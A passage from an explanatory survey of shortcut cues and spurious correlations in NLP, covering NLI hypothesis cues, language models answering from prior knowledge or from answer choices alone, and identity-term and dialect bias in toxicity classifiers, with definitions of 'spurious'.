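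- **The model's confidence matches the default's reliability.** If nine in ten gifts are welcome, a model that knows nothing else should be about 90% confident that this one was.
- **It holds where people use the model.** A model that learned in 2022 that Biden was president has given the wrong answer since January 2025. The habit of reading an undated question as a question about the present is still sound.

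The correlation between "cat" and contradiction fails the last condition almost everywhere outside SNLI. A premise about a sleeping cat may override the correlation in some models but not others, so each model needs testing.

The most direct test of overriding keeps the cue and changes what surrounds it, as HANS does with word overlap. Changing the cue while keeping the rest fixed also helps. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which examines how language models judge where an AI agent made a mistake, moves a cue within the record of the agent's steps and leaves the mistake where it was, so any change in the answer must come from moving the cue.

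### Do models ignore the premise?

A classifier given only the hypothesis, without the premise, does surprisingly well on SNLI and MNLI. This shows that the hypothesis contains cues that can serve as a shortcut to the label, but it doesn't show that a model given both sentences relies on them.

The failures of partial-input baselines are also hard to interpret. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) copied every SNLI example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can then do no better than chance, while a model that sees both sentences can get everything right by reading the label from the premise. In another version, they put one code word in the premise and one in the hypothesis, so that the pair revealed the label through a trivial shortcut but neither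 sentence did alone.

They also looked for shortcuts of this kind in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model had missed. In one of them, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera", which led the model to correctly answer "contradiction".

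Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word looks useless to a person. But people usually smile for a camera, so a reader who had to guess from one word might well reach the same answer. This could be the kind of common-sense default that Schwartz and Stanovsky want to keep. It could also just reflect that SNLI's premises describe photos. Either way, the full premise includes the fact that the boy is smiling, so a model given the full premise doesn't need to guess.

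Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether the premise overrides the guess a model would make from the hypothesis alone. They compare the situation to a person studying for a task from examples that allow cheating. The person has to cheat if the context is removed, but may still learn the task properly from the full examples.

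They trained RoBERTa-base on SNLI, using both the premise and the hypothesis. They then picked test examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple model based on word sequences had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed. For instance, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field, but it follows from the edited premise, in which the ox is carrying her through the Sahara. They made 50 edits for each type of label change, and RoBERTa's accuracy on them was as follows.

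| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%. A model that kept giving the original label would have scored zero, so in most cases the premise overrode the hypothesis. The new premises didn't contain easy clues, since the simple word-based model scored only 16% on them.

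Still, RoBERTa got most of the changes from neutral to entailment wrong, despite scoring 91% on ordinary SNLI examples. SNLI's writers often added a purpose to neutral hypotheses, and perhaps the model kept associating those purposes with "neutral" even when the new premise confirmed them. On a related task, where a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, accuracy was about 75%. For a small cluster of those examples, the model stayed highly confident in the old answer after the edit, so its confidence there did not reflect its accuracy.

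Elazar and colleagues reached a less favourable result for MNLI. They replaced each premise with one taken at random from another example. A model that had first answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should then switch to "neutral", because the two sentences are no longer related. This expected label was right for all 50 pairs they checked by hand. Twelve fine-tuned models switched in only 47% to 82% of cases. On RTE, a dataset with weaker hypothesis cues, the models that had learned the task switched in 97% to 100% of cases.

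Models do not always rely on the shortcuts in their training data. In SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, models could do very well with only part of the input, but those trained on the full input changed their answers about 98% of the time when the passage no longer matched the question.

Without examples in its prompt, GPT-3 switched to "neutral" for 93% of the mismatched MNLI pairs. With three examples of each label, its ordinary accuracy rose, but it switched for only 62% of the pairs. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have thought the longer prompt was better.

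The MNLI results look like a failure to override a correlation, but the models may instead never have learned that "neutral" is the right label for unrelated pairs. MNLI's writers always wrote about the premise in front of them, so the training data contained almost no such pairs. When Elazar and colleagues added mismatched pairs to the training data of T5-large, the share of correct switches rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. Both explanations fit this result. Under either one, the original behaviour is a defect for a developer who wants to check claims against search results, where unrelated pairs are common.

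A model can also pass this test by relying on word overlap, because random sentence pairs share few words, but such a model would fail on HANS.

All these experiments used models from before 2024. A later paper, *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025), tested a fine-tuned RoBERTa on premises that contained no useful information. The model was 23.3 points more accurate on hypotheses with known cues than on those without them. RoBERTa is an old model, so the result mainly confirms that fine-tuning on SNLI teaches it to use the hypothesis when the premise doesn't help.

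### When the hypothesis is already known to be true

Large language models can also answer from the hypothesis alone by using what they learned in training about whether it is true. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, had three models label each hypothesis in a dataset as true, false or unknown. They then gave the models the same hypotheses with premises that should not support them. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas".

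When given random premises, the models answered "entailment" about twice as often if they had called the hypothesis true (1.9 times as often for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B). Not all of these answers were errors, since a manual check found that about 10% of the random premises happened to entail the hypothesis.

McKenna and colleagues also compared ordinary examples where this cue gives the right answer with ones where it gives the wrong answer. "Google bought YouTube" entails the familiar fact "Google owns YouTube", so the cue helps. It misleads in the reverse direction, because "Google bought YouTube" is just as familiar but doesn't follow from ownership. In the table, a score of 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. In the last two columns, phrases such as "location X" replace the names.

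| Model | Cue right | Cue wrong | Cue right, no names | Cue wrong, no names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

Removing the names made the models worse where the cue helped and better where it misled, which suggests that facts the models associated with the names had influenced their answers. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the effect resembles reliance on hypothesis cues but comes from pretraining, not from artifacts in a labelled dataset. Balancing the NLI examples would therefore probably not remove it.

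This may not be a defect. The dataset's question is "Given [premise], is it true that [hypothesis]?" Someone who knows that Bush was governor of Texas could reasonably answer yes, whatever the premise. On this reading, the models used good evidence to judge whether the hypothesis was true, but the researchers scored them on whether it followed from the premise.

That defence is only partly convincing. The prompts offered "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" as answers and included four worked examples with explanations. Telling the models to ignore what they knew also made little difference. McKenna and colleagues describe a company that uses a language model to answer questions from its staff rulebook. If the rulebook doesn't mention a rule that is common elsewhere, the model might report the rule anyway. Even if the model's general knowledge were accurate, the answer would be wrong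 because the context failed to override that knowledge.

McKenna and colleagues also found a weaker cue. The models were more likely to answer "entailment" when the premise used a rarer expression than the hypothesis. This cue often gives the right answer, because specific words such as "sprint" tend to be rarer than the general words they entail, such as "run". But with random premises and no names, it made false answers of "entailment" 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely. Word frequency is reasonable partial evidence of which of two related words is more specific, but it isn't evidence that the words are related.

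*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) explains formally when a prompt fails to override what a model learned before. Suppose pretraining favours a shortcut over the correct reasoning by 100 to 1. If the prompt can change these odds by a factor of at most 20, the shortcut is still favoured by 5 to 1. If the prompt could change them by a factor of 200, the correct reasoning would be favoured by 2 to 1. A default can therefore be sensible in itself but too strong for the available evidence to correct.

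### Answering multiple-choice questions without the question

A language model can often pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question from the answer choices alone. In 2024, Balepur and colleagues gave four models only the answer choices from three tests: HellaSwag, the school science test ARC, and MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the letter that was most often correct.

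They tested three explanations. To check for memorised answers, they kept the question but made all four choices identical or left them out, so a model could give the correct letter only by remembering it. The models scored barely above the baseline. They also had the models judge each choice separately. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all the choices together, so they were probably comparing choices.

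The remaining explanation was that a model might infer the original question from the choices. When LLaMA-2 wrote a question to fit the choices and then answered it, it was about as accurate as when it answered from the choices alone. Balepur and colleagues examined 43 cases in which LLaMA-2's question made sense and its answer was correct. In 42% of them, its question meant the same as the original.

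Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the choices-only test with 12 newer models, including some that write out their reasoning before answering. All scored well above chance without the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and test when the models saw both the question and the choices, but in only 15 when they saw just the choices.

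The written reasoning gives some idea of how the models did it. In one case a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In another, the choices were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and the model chose the engine because it was the only thing that didn't belong in a kitchen. The missing question was which item could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle and was wrong.

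For other answers, the models used real knowledge by recalling facts, ruling out choices that were false in themselves, or inferring the question. When they inferred a question on ARC, it matched the original in 83% of cases where they answered correctly and 9% where they answered incorrectly. Inferring the question can therefore work, but these figures don't measure how much of the total success it explains. The written reasoning passed three standard checks, but it does not always reflect what led to an answer.

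Balepur and colleagues conclude that answering correctly without seeing the question isn't always a flaw. That seems right, since the instructions told the models to use any strategy, and a sensible guess is the best anyone can do with missing information. A model that rules out a false statement about spiders relies on a fact that holds in any test, but picking the odd one out works only if the test's author was careless.

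Whether either habit does harm depends on how much models rely on it when they can see the question. On ARC and MMLU, accuracy was much higher with the question than without it, so the models were not answering from the choices alone. On a harder test with graduate-level questions, three models did about equally well with and without the question when they answered directly, and the question made a noticeable difference only when they reasoned first. A stricter test would keep the same choices and change the question so that a different choice became correct.

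### What current models do with cues

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* provides the most direct recent evidence on NLI cues, using examples designed so that no model could have memorised them. The premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, and two language models wrote the hypotheses, either in the style of MNLI or without well-known cues such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept those on which the labels agreed. They then tested eight other language models.

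With complete sentences, the models correctly labelled 93% to 98% of the pairs without cues, compared with 98% to 100% of the pairs in the MNLI style. They therefore don't need the cues. The cues may explain the small difference, but the hypotheses without cues were also longer and may have been harder.

Damaging the sentences showed that the models can nevertheless use the cues. When nouns were removed, the models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance accuracy on pairs in the MNLI style and 37% to 57% on pairs without the cues. When only nouns and verbs were left, which removed words such as "not" and "never", all seven models tested this way instead kept more on the pairs without cues (62% to 74%) than on those in the MNLI style (42% to 59%).

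The models fall back on the wording of the hypothesis when the content has been removed and rarely need it otherwise. A sound default should give way to other evidence like this. An ideal reader might answer "neutral" or refuse to answer when a sentence has lost its nouns, but the task didn't allow refusal. The researchers measured only accuracy, so the results don't show whether the models become suitably less confident when they are guessing.

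The older finding that models can use a cue in MNLI therefore still holds, but the inference that a high score must depend on that cue looks weaker than ever. The eight models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro but not the strongest models of late 2026.

In the closest thing to an update of the work on known facts, the same researchers removed the evidence from 1,519 yes/no questions about biomedicine. The models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, measured by how well they ranked "yes" questions above "no" questions. On the three most recent test sets, a classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the questions contained few superficial cues. The models had most likely learned the biomedical facts in pretraining. That knowledge helps someone who wants the right answer, but it is a risk for someone who wants to know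 what a particular study found. The experiment did not include passages that contradict facts the models had learned.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether one fact could overturn a default, using everyday decisions instead of NLI. They started with a question that had spread on social media, which was whether someone should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most chatbots recommended walking, though the car has to be there. Answering "drive" doesn't prove understanding, because a model might always recommend driving as the safer answer. Li and colleagues therefore also asked about walking to the car wash to buy a gift card, which doesn't require the car.

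They wrote 100 such pairs, each differing by a few words at most, and had people confirm that the change reversed the better choice. The table shows how often four of the ten models and the human raters chose the more demanding option, such as driving.

| | When a fact required it | When nothing required it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
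| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Nine of the ten models adapted to the change less well than the human raters, though the comparison somewhat favours people because their ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement but often assumed one that wasn't there. It would have ranked first on a test with only questions where the requirement was real, but it ranked fourth on the paired test. Asking models to list the necessary conditions before answering did not reliably help, and it made GPT-5.4 assume unnecessary requirements more often.

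Li and colleagues also measured how distance and the need for the car affected the answers of seven open-weight models. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded the log-odds of walking, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "walk" to that of "drive". Walking became less likely as the distance grew, in much the same way whether the person was going to the car wash or to a coffee shop. The need for the car only lowered the log-odds by a roughly constant amount.

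If a short distance puts the log-odds of walking at 8 and the need for the car subtracts 5, the result is 3, or a 95% chance of answering "walk". If a longer distance puts the log-odds at 2, the same subtraction gives −3, or a 95% chance of "drive". Adding and subtracting log-odds suits partial evidence, such as the rating in a film review, but not the car wash question, because no distance is short enough to make the car unnecessary.

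## Predictive features that are ruled out on other grounds

So far, the objection to a feature has been that it leads to wrong answers somewhere, such as on rewritten texts or a new website. In toxicity detection, there may be good reason to exclude a word or dialect as a feature even when it predicts the recorded label across datasets and changing it changes that label. Using it may be unfair to the people who write the texts, or the recorded label may itself be wrong.

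### "Gay" in Wikipedia comments

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained a neural network on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's article discussion pages. The network gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". In the training data, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If the training data had the same share of toxic comments as the test set, about 9.6%, then 58% of the training comments with "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). The same calculation gives 38% for "homosexual" and 10% for "feminist".

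To balance the data, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms and were almost certainly harmless. They then tested the model on templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___", where the correct label doesn't depend on which group is named. Differences between the terms' false-alarm rates shrank by 29%, and performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. Adding the same number of random passages did not help.

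Dixon and colleagues distinguish this bias in a model from unfairness, which depends on how people use the scores. If a website deletes every comment above some score, it becomes harder to discuss anything that involves the word "gay". If moderators read every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" appear sooner and other writers have to wait. If the website instead publishes all approved comments at once, the bias may not disadvantage anyone.

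### Dialect and mistaken labels

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used a program that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. In a dataset of 24,783 tweets, this estimated probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". In another dataset, of about 100,000 tweets, its correlation with the label "abusive" was 0.35.

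A classifier trained on the smaller dataset wrongly labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English more typical of white users. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), presumably because most tweets in that dialect were labelled offensive in the data. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better on African American English and missed its much higher false positive rate.

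The correlation alone does not show that the labels are wrong, so Sap and colleagues asked paid workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. Workers given no further information answered yes for 42.5% of the tweets in African American English. The rate was 33.1% among workers who saw the tweet's likely dialect and 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. Since the tweets were the same, some of the original labels probably reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect.

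The experiment is limited because some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three quarters of the workers were white. Sap and colleagues also assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and acknowledge that checking this would require a deep understanding of social norms.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises two later findings that support their interpretation. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Classifiers trained on five different Twitter datasets all predicted abuse more often for tweets in this dialect, so the correlation is not limited to one dataset.

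Dialect may even be necessary to the recorded label. Perspective API, a widely used moderation service, rated "I saw his ass yesterday" as 95% likely to be toxic and "I saw him yesterday" as 6%. If annotators also label only the first sentence as toxic, rewriting it as the second changes its label. Dialect would then pass the tests for informative, stable and necessary features, because they all assume the recorded label is correct. Evaluation on held-out data makes the same assumption. If annotators wrongly mark 40 of 100 harmless tweets as offensive, a classifier that reproduces every label gets a perfect score but misjudges 40 tweets.

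### When the insults are real

The correlation between "gay" and toxicity may also come partly from annotators' prejudices, as Bansal and Sharma suspected when they estimated the word's effect. But people do insult some groups more than others, which Bell and Wang (2024) call "a true, stable, yet unfortunate fact" in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) mentions another possible source of the correlation, the way researchers choose which texts to label. For example, the smaller of the two Twitter datasets began with a search for terms from a database of hate speech.

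Relabelling by people who know the community can help tell these cases apart. The correlation should shrink if the original labels were mistaken, but it will remain if the insults are real, because those labels were already correct.

A real correlation provides some evidence about the label, so ignoring it can reduce accuracy. By Dixon and colleagues' figures, "gay" appears in 3% of toxic comments and about 0.23% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 13. Suppose a comment has a 10% chance of being toxic based on the rest of its text. If the word and the rest of the text are independent among comments with the same label, the word raises this chance to about 59%. A website that deletes comments with a chance above 50% would delete this one but keep the same comment about tall people.

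Deleting such comments would be right more often than wrong, but about 41% of those deleted would be harmless comments, removed because other people use the same word in insults. A website can use statistics to calculate how many harmless comments it would lose for each insult it removed, but not how many it should accept losing.

### Sentences in which the group matters

The obvious remedy is to require the same prediction whichever group a comment names. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, tried this with neural networks trained on Wikipedia comments. One method replaced all identity terms with a single placeholder. Another added a penalty to the training loss,

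λ · |g(x) − g(x′)|,

where g is the model's score before conversion to a probability, x is a comment, and x′ is the same comment with a different identity term. The table shows the predicted probability of toxicity.

| Sentence | Ordinary training | Placeholder | Penalty, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

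Both methods made the predictions equal, but the placeholder did so partly by making a harmless sentence about straight people look toxic.

A classifier should not always make the same prediction for two sentences that differ only in the identity term. "That's so gay" is a common insult, whereas "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. In the vocabulary used for negation, the identity term is irrelevant in "Some people are gay" but necessary in "That's so gay". Stereotypes create similar pairs, because a remark may repeat a familiar slander about one group but make no sense about another.

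Of 83 toxic comments that the ordinary model caught and the model with the strong penalty missed, one of the researchers judged that 27 had an asymmetric counterfactual. The model with the strong penalty also corrected 20 of the ordinary model's errors, none of which involved an asymmetric counterfactual. On this one person's reading, blanket invariance therefore explains about a third of the new errors.

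Garg and colleagues also tried applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where they expected fewer asymmetric pairs. The penalty still affected toxic comments, where the average difference in predictions after swapping terms fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The model had learned to represent the identity terms in nearly the same way, and it used those representations in every comment. Demir and colleagues address this problem by labeling pairs that should match separately from pairs that should differ, but someone has to judge each pair.

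### Demographic parity and equalized odds

A developer can compare how often a classifier flags comments about different groups of people, instead of swapping words in individual comments. Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of comments about each group. Equalized odds applies the same requirement separately to toxic comments and to harmless ones.

Veitch and colleagues connected both criteria to counterfactual invariance. Under their assumptions, an invariant classifier satisfies either f(X) ⊥ Z or f(X) ⊥ Z given Y, depending on how the data arose. When Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex, the first condition is demographic parity and the second is equalized odds. They suggest that developers could treat invariance as the basic requirement and derive the group criterion from it, but leave open whether this would be ethically sound.

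Equalized odds and demographic parity can conflict. Suppose a website has 1,000 comments about group A, 300 of them toxic, and 1,000 about group B, 100 of them toxic. A classifier that makes no mistakes flags 30% of the comments about A and 10% of those about B, which satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity. To flag equal shares, it would have to miss toxic comments about A or flag harmless ones about B.

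Equalized odds therefore makes more sense when the insults are real. It is less useful when the labels are wrong, because developers measure it against those labels, and a classifier that copies every mistake will pass. Demographic parity doesn't use the labels. If tweets are equally toxic on average in every dialect, as Sap and colleagues assume, a large difference in the share flagged suggests a problem that equalized odds could miss.

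Invariance also does not guarantee demographic parity in toxicity classification. Readers label comments that already exist, so the text causes the label. In this setting, the theorem implies that an invariant classifier will satisfy demographic parity if a confounder produces the correlation, but it assumes that the part of the text unaffected by the group's name is independent of the name. This assumption fails if hostile writers both name group A more often and use more insults. A classifier that reads only the insults will not change its prediction when someone swaps the group's name, yet it will flag comments about A more often. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, and that their penalty then discards more information than necessary.

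Invariance also did not produce equalized odds in the experiments by Garg and colleagues. With the strong penalty, the average gap between identity terms in the share of comments classified correctly fell from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points for harmless comments but rose from 8.2 to 11.2 for toxic ones.

### Language models as moderators

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 with about five million queries. They replaced words for minority groups with words for the corresponding majority and compared the scores. For most minority groups, the text naming the minority received a higher hate score, by an average of 0.24 for "gay" on a scale from 0 to 1. However, texts with words for Latino people often scored slightly lower than those with words for white people. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased.

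The services also missed hateful texts that contained no obvious cue. On a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech, Perspective API flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Relying on particular words can thus silence harmless writers without protecting the groups those words refer to.

Many platforms now use language models that receive a written moderation policy. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight such systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed and use with pride or affection. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how well the systems agreed with the majority view of annotators from those groups. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all the posts. WildGuard, designed mainly for chatbot conversations, flagged every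 reclaimed use as harmful.

Giving models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved some and made others worse. Telling ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, that reclaimed language was allowed lowered its estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so much of its improvement came from becoming more lenient in general. The tests used GPT-4o and several smaller models, so they provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

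The labels were uncertain too. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected them for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* from 21 members of the groups concerned. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, these annotators scored only 0.06 to 0.21, depending on the slur. A majority vote among people who disagree this much is an unreliable standard, and even a model that interpreted every post correctly might not match it. This weakens the evidence from the low kappa scores, though it does not excuse a system that flags every reclaimed use.

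When annotators don't know the dialect of a tweet, their label may be a mistake that better-informed annotators would correct. But some of these tweets may have no single correct label, because the answer depends on who wrote the tweet or on the reader's own experience.

### What researchers mean by "spurious"

Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers about spurious correlations and shortcuts. They categorized each paper by its explanation of what was wrong with such correlations, and a paper could fall into more than one category.

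| Meaning | What a model should use | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | Correlations that hold in new data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | Correlations relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | Correlations that do no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | Correlations that a person would use | 53 (18%) |
| Causal definition | Correlations that reflect cause and effect | 12 (4%) |

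They argue that the four common meanings of "spurious" all depend on something researchers often leave unstated. Relevance depends on the task, and human-likeness depends on how people do it. Generalizability depends on which new data matter, since no correlation holds in every possible dataset. Harmfulness depends on which harms to avoid, and sometimes on whether a model should reflect the world as it is. For example, most nurses are women, but an image generator that shows only female nurses reinforces a stereotype.

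A feature can be spurious in one sense of the word but not in another. The link between the word "gay" and toxicity may hold in new data, but it is irrelevant to most individual comments, and using it can do harm. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder".

The 4% figure probably understates the role of causal reasoning. Bell and Wang quote Joshi and colleagues to illustrate relevance and Arjovsky and colleagues to illustrate generalizability, but both quoted papers rely on ideas about cause and effect.

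### Purpose or causal structure?

Others hold that causal structure determines whether a feature is spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) gives the usual statistical definition, in which a correlation is spurious if it is a coincidence or results from an outside variable. An advantage of this definition is that people can be wrong about whether a correlation meets it. Once a developer has decided what "toxic" means, their preferences do not affect whether swapping "gay" for "straight" makes a sentence less toxic.

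Whether the causal definition allows a feature depends on which label the classifier is meant to predict. Dialect affects whether annotators call a tweet offensive, but if Sap and colleagues are right, it has much less effect on whether the tweet is offensive to people who know the dialect. The causal definition therefore allows dialect as a feature for predicting annotators' answers but rules out much of its influence when the goal is to detect abuse.

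Even with the label fixed, the causal facts do not determine how to use a correlation. Bell and Wang note that the brightness of the night could help predict the tides without affecting them, because both depend on the moon. A moderator might reasonably use the word "gay" to decide which comments to check first for abuse, but not to decide which to delete automatically. The causal structure is the same for both uses, but the consequences of a mistake differ, as does the person who bears them. Gardner and colleagues similarly accept "amazing" for classifying reviews but not for testing understanding.

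The final decision to call a feature spurious is therefore always a judgement about purpose, but much of the reasoning behind it is factual. Two developers who both want to protect people from abuse may still disagree about whether a dialect is a sign of abuse. The experiment by Sap and colleagues is directly relevant to that disagreement because it tested whether annotators would give the same answers if they knew more about the writer.
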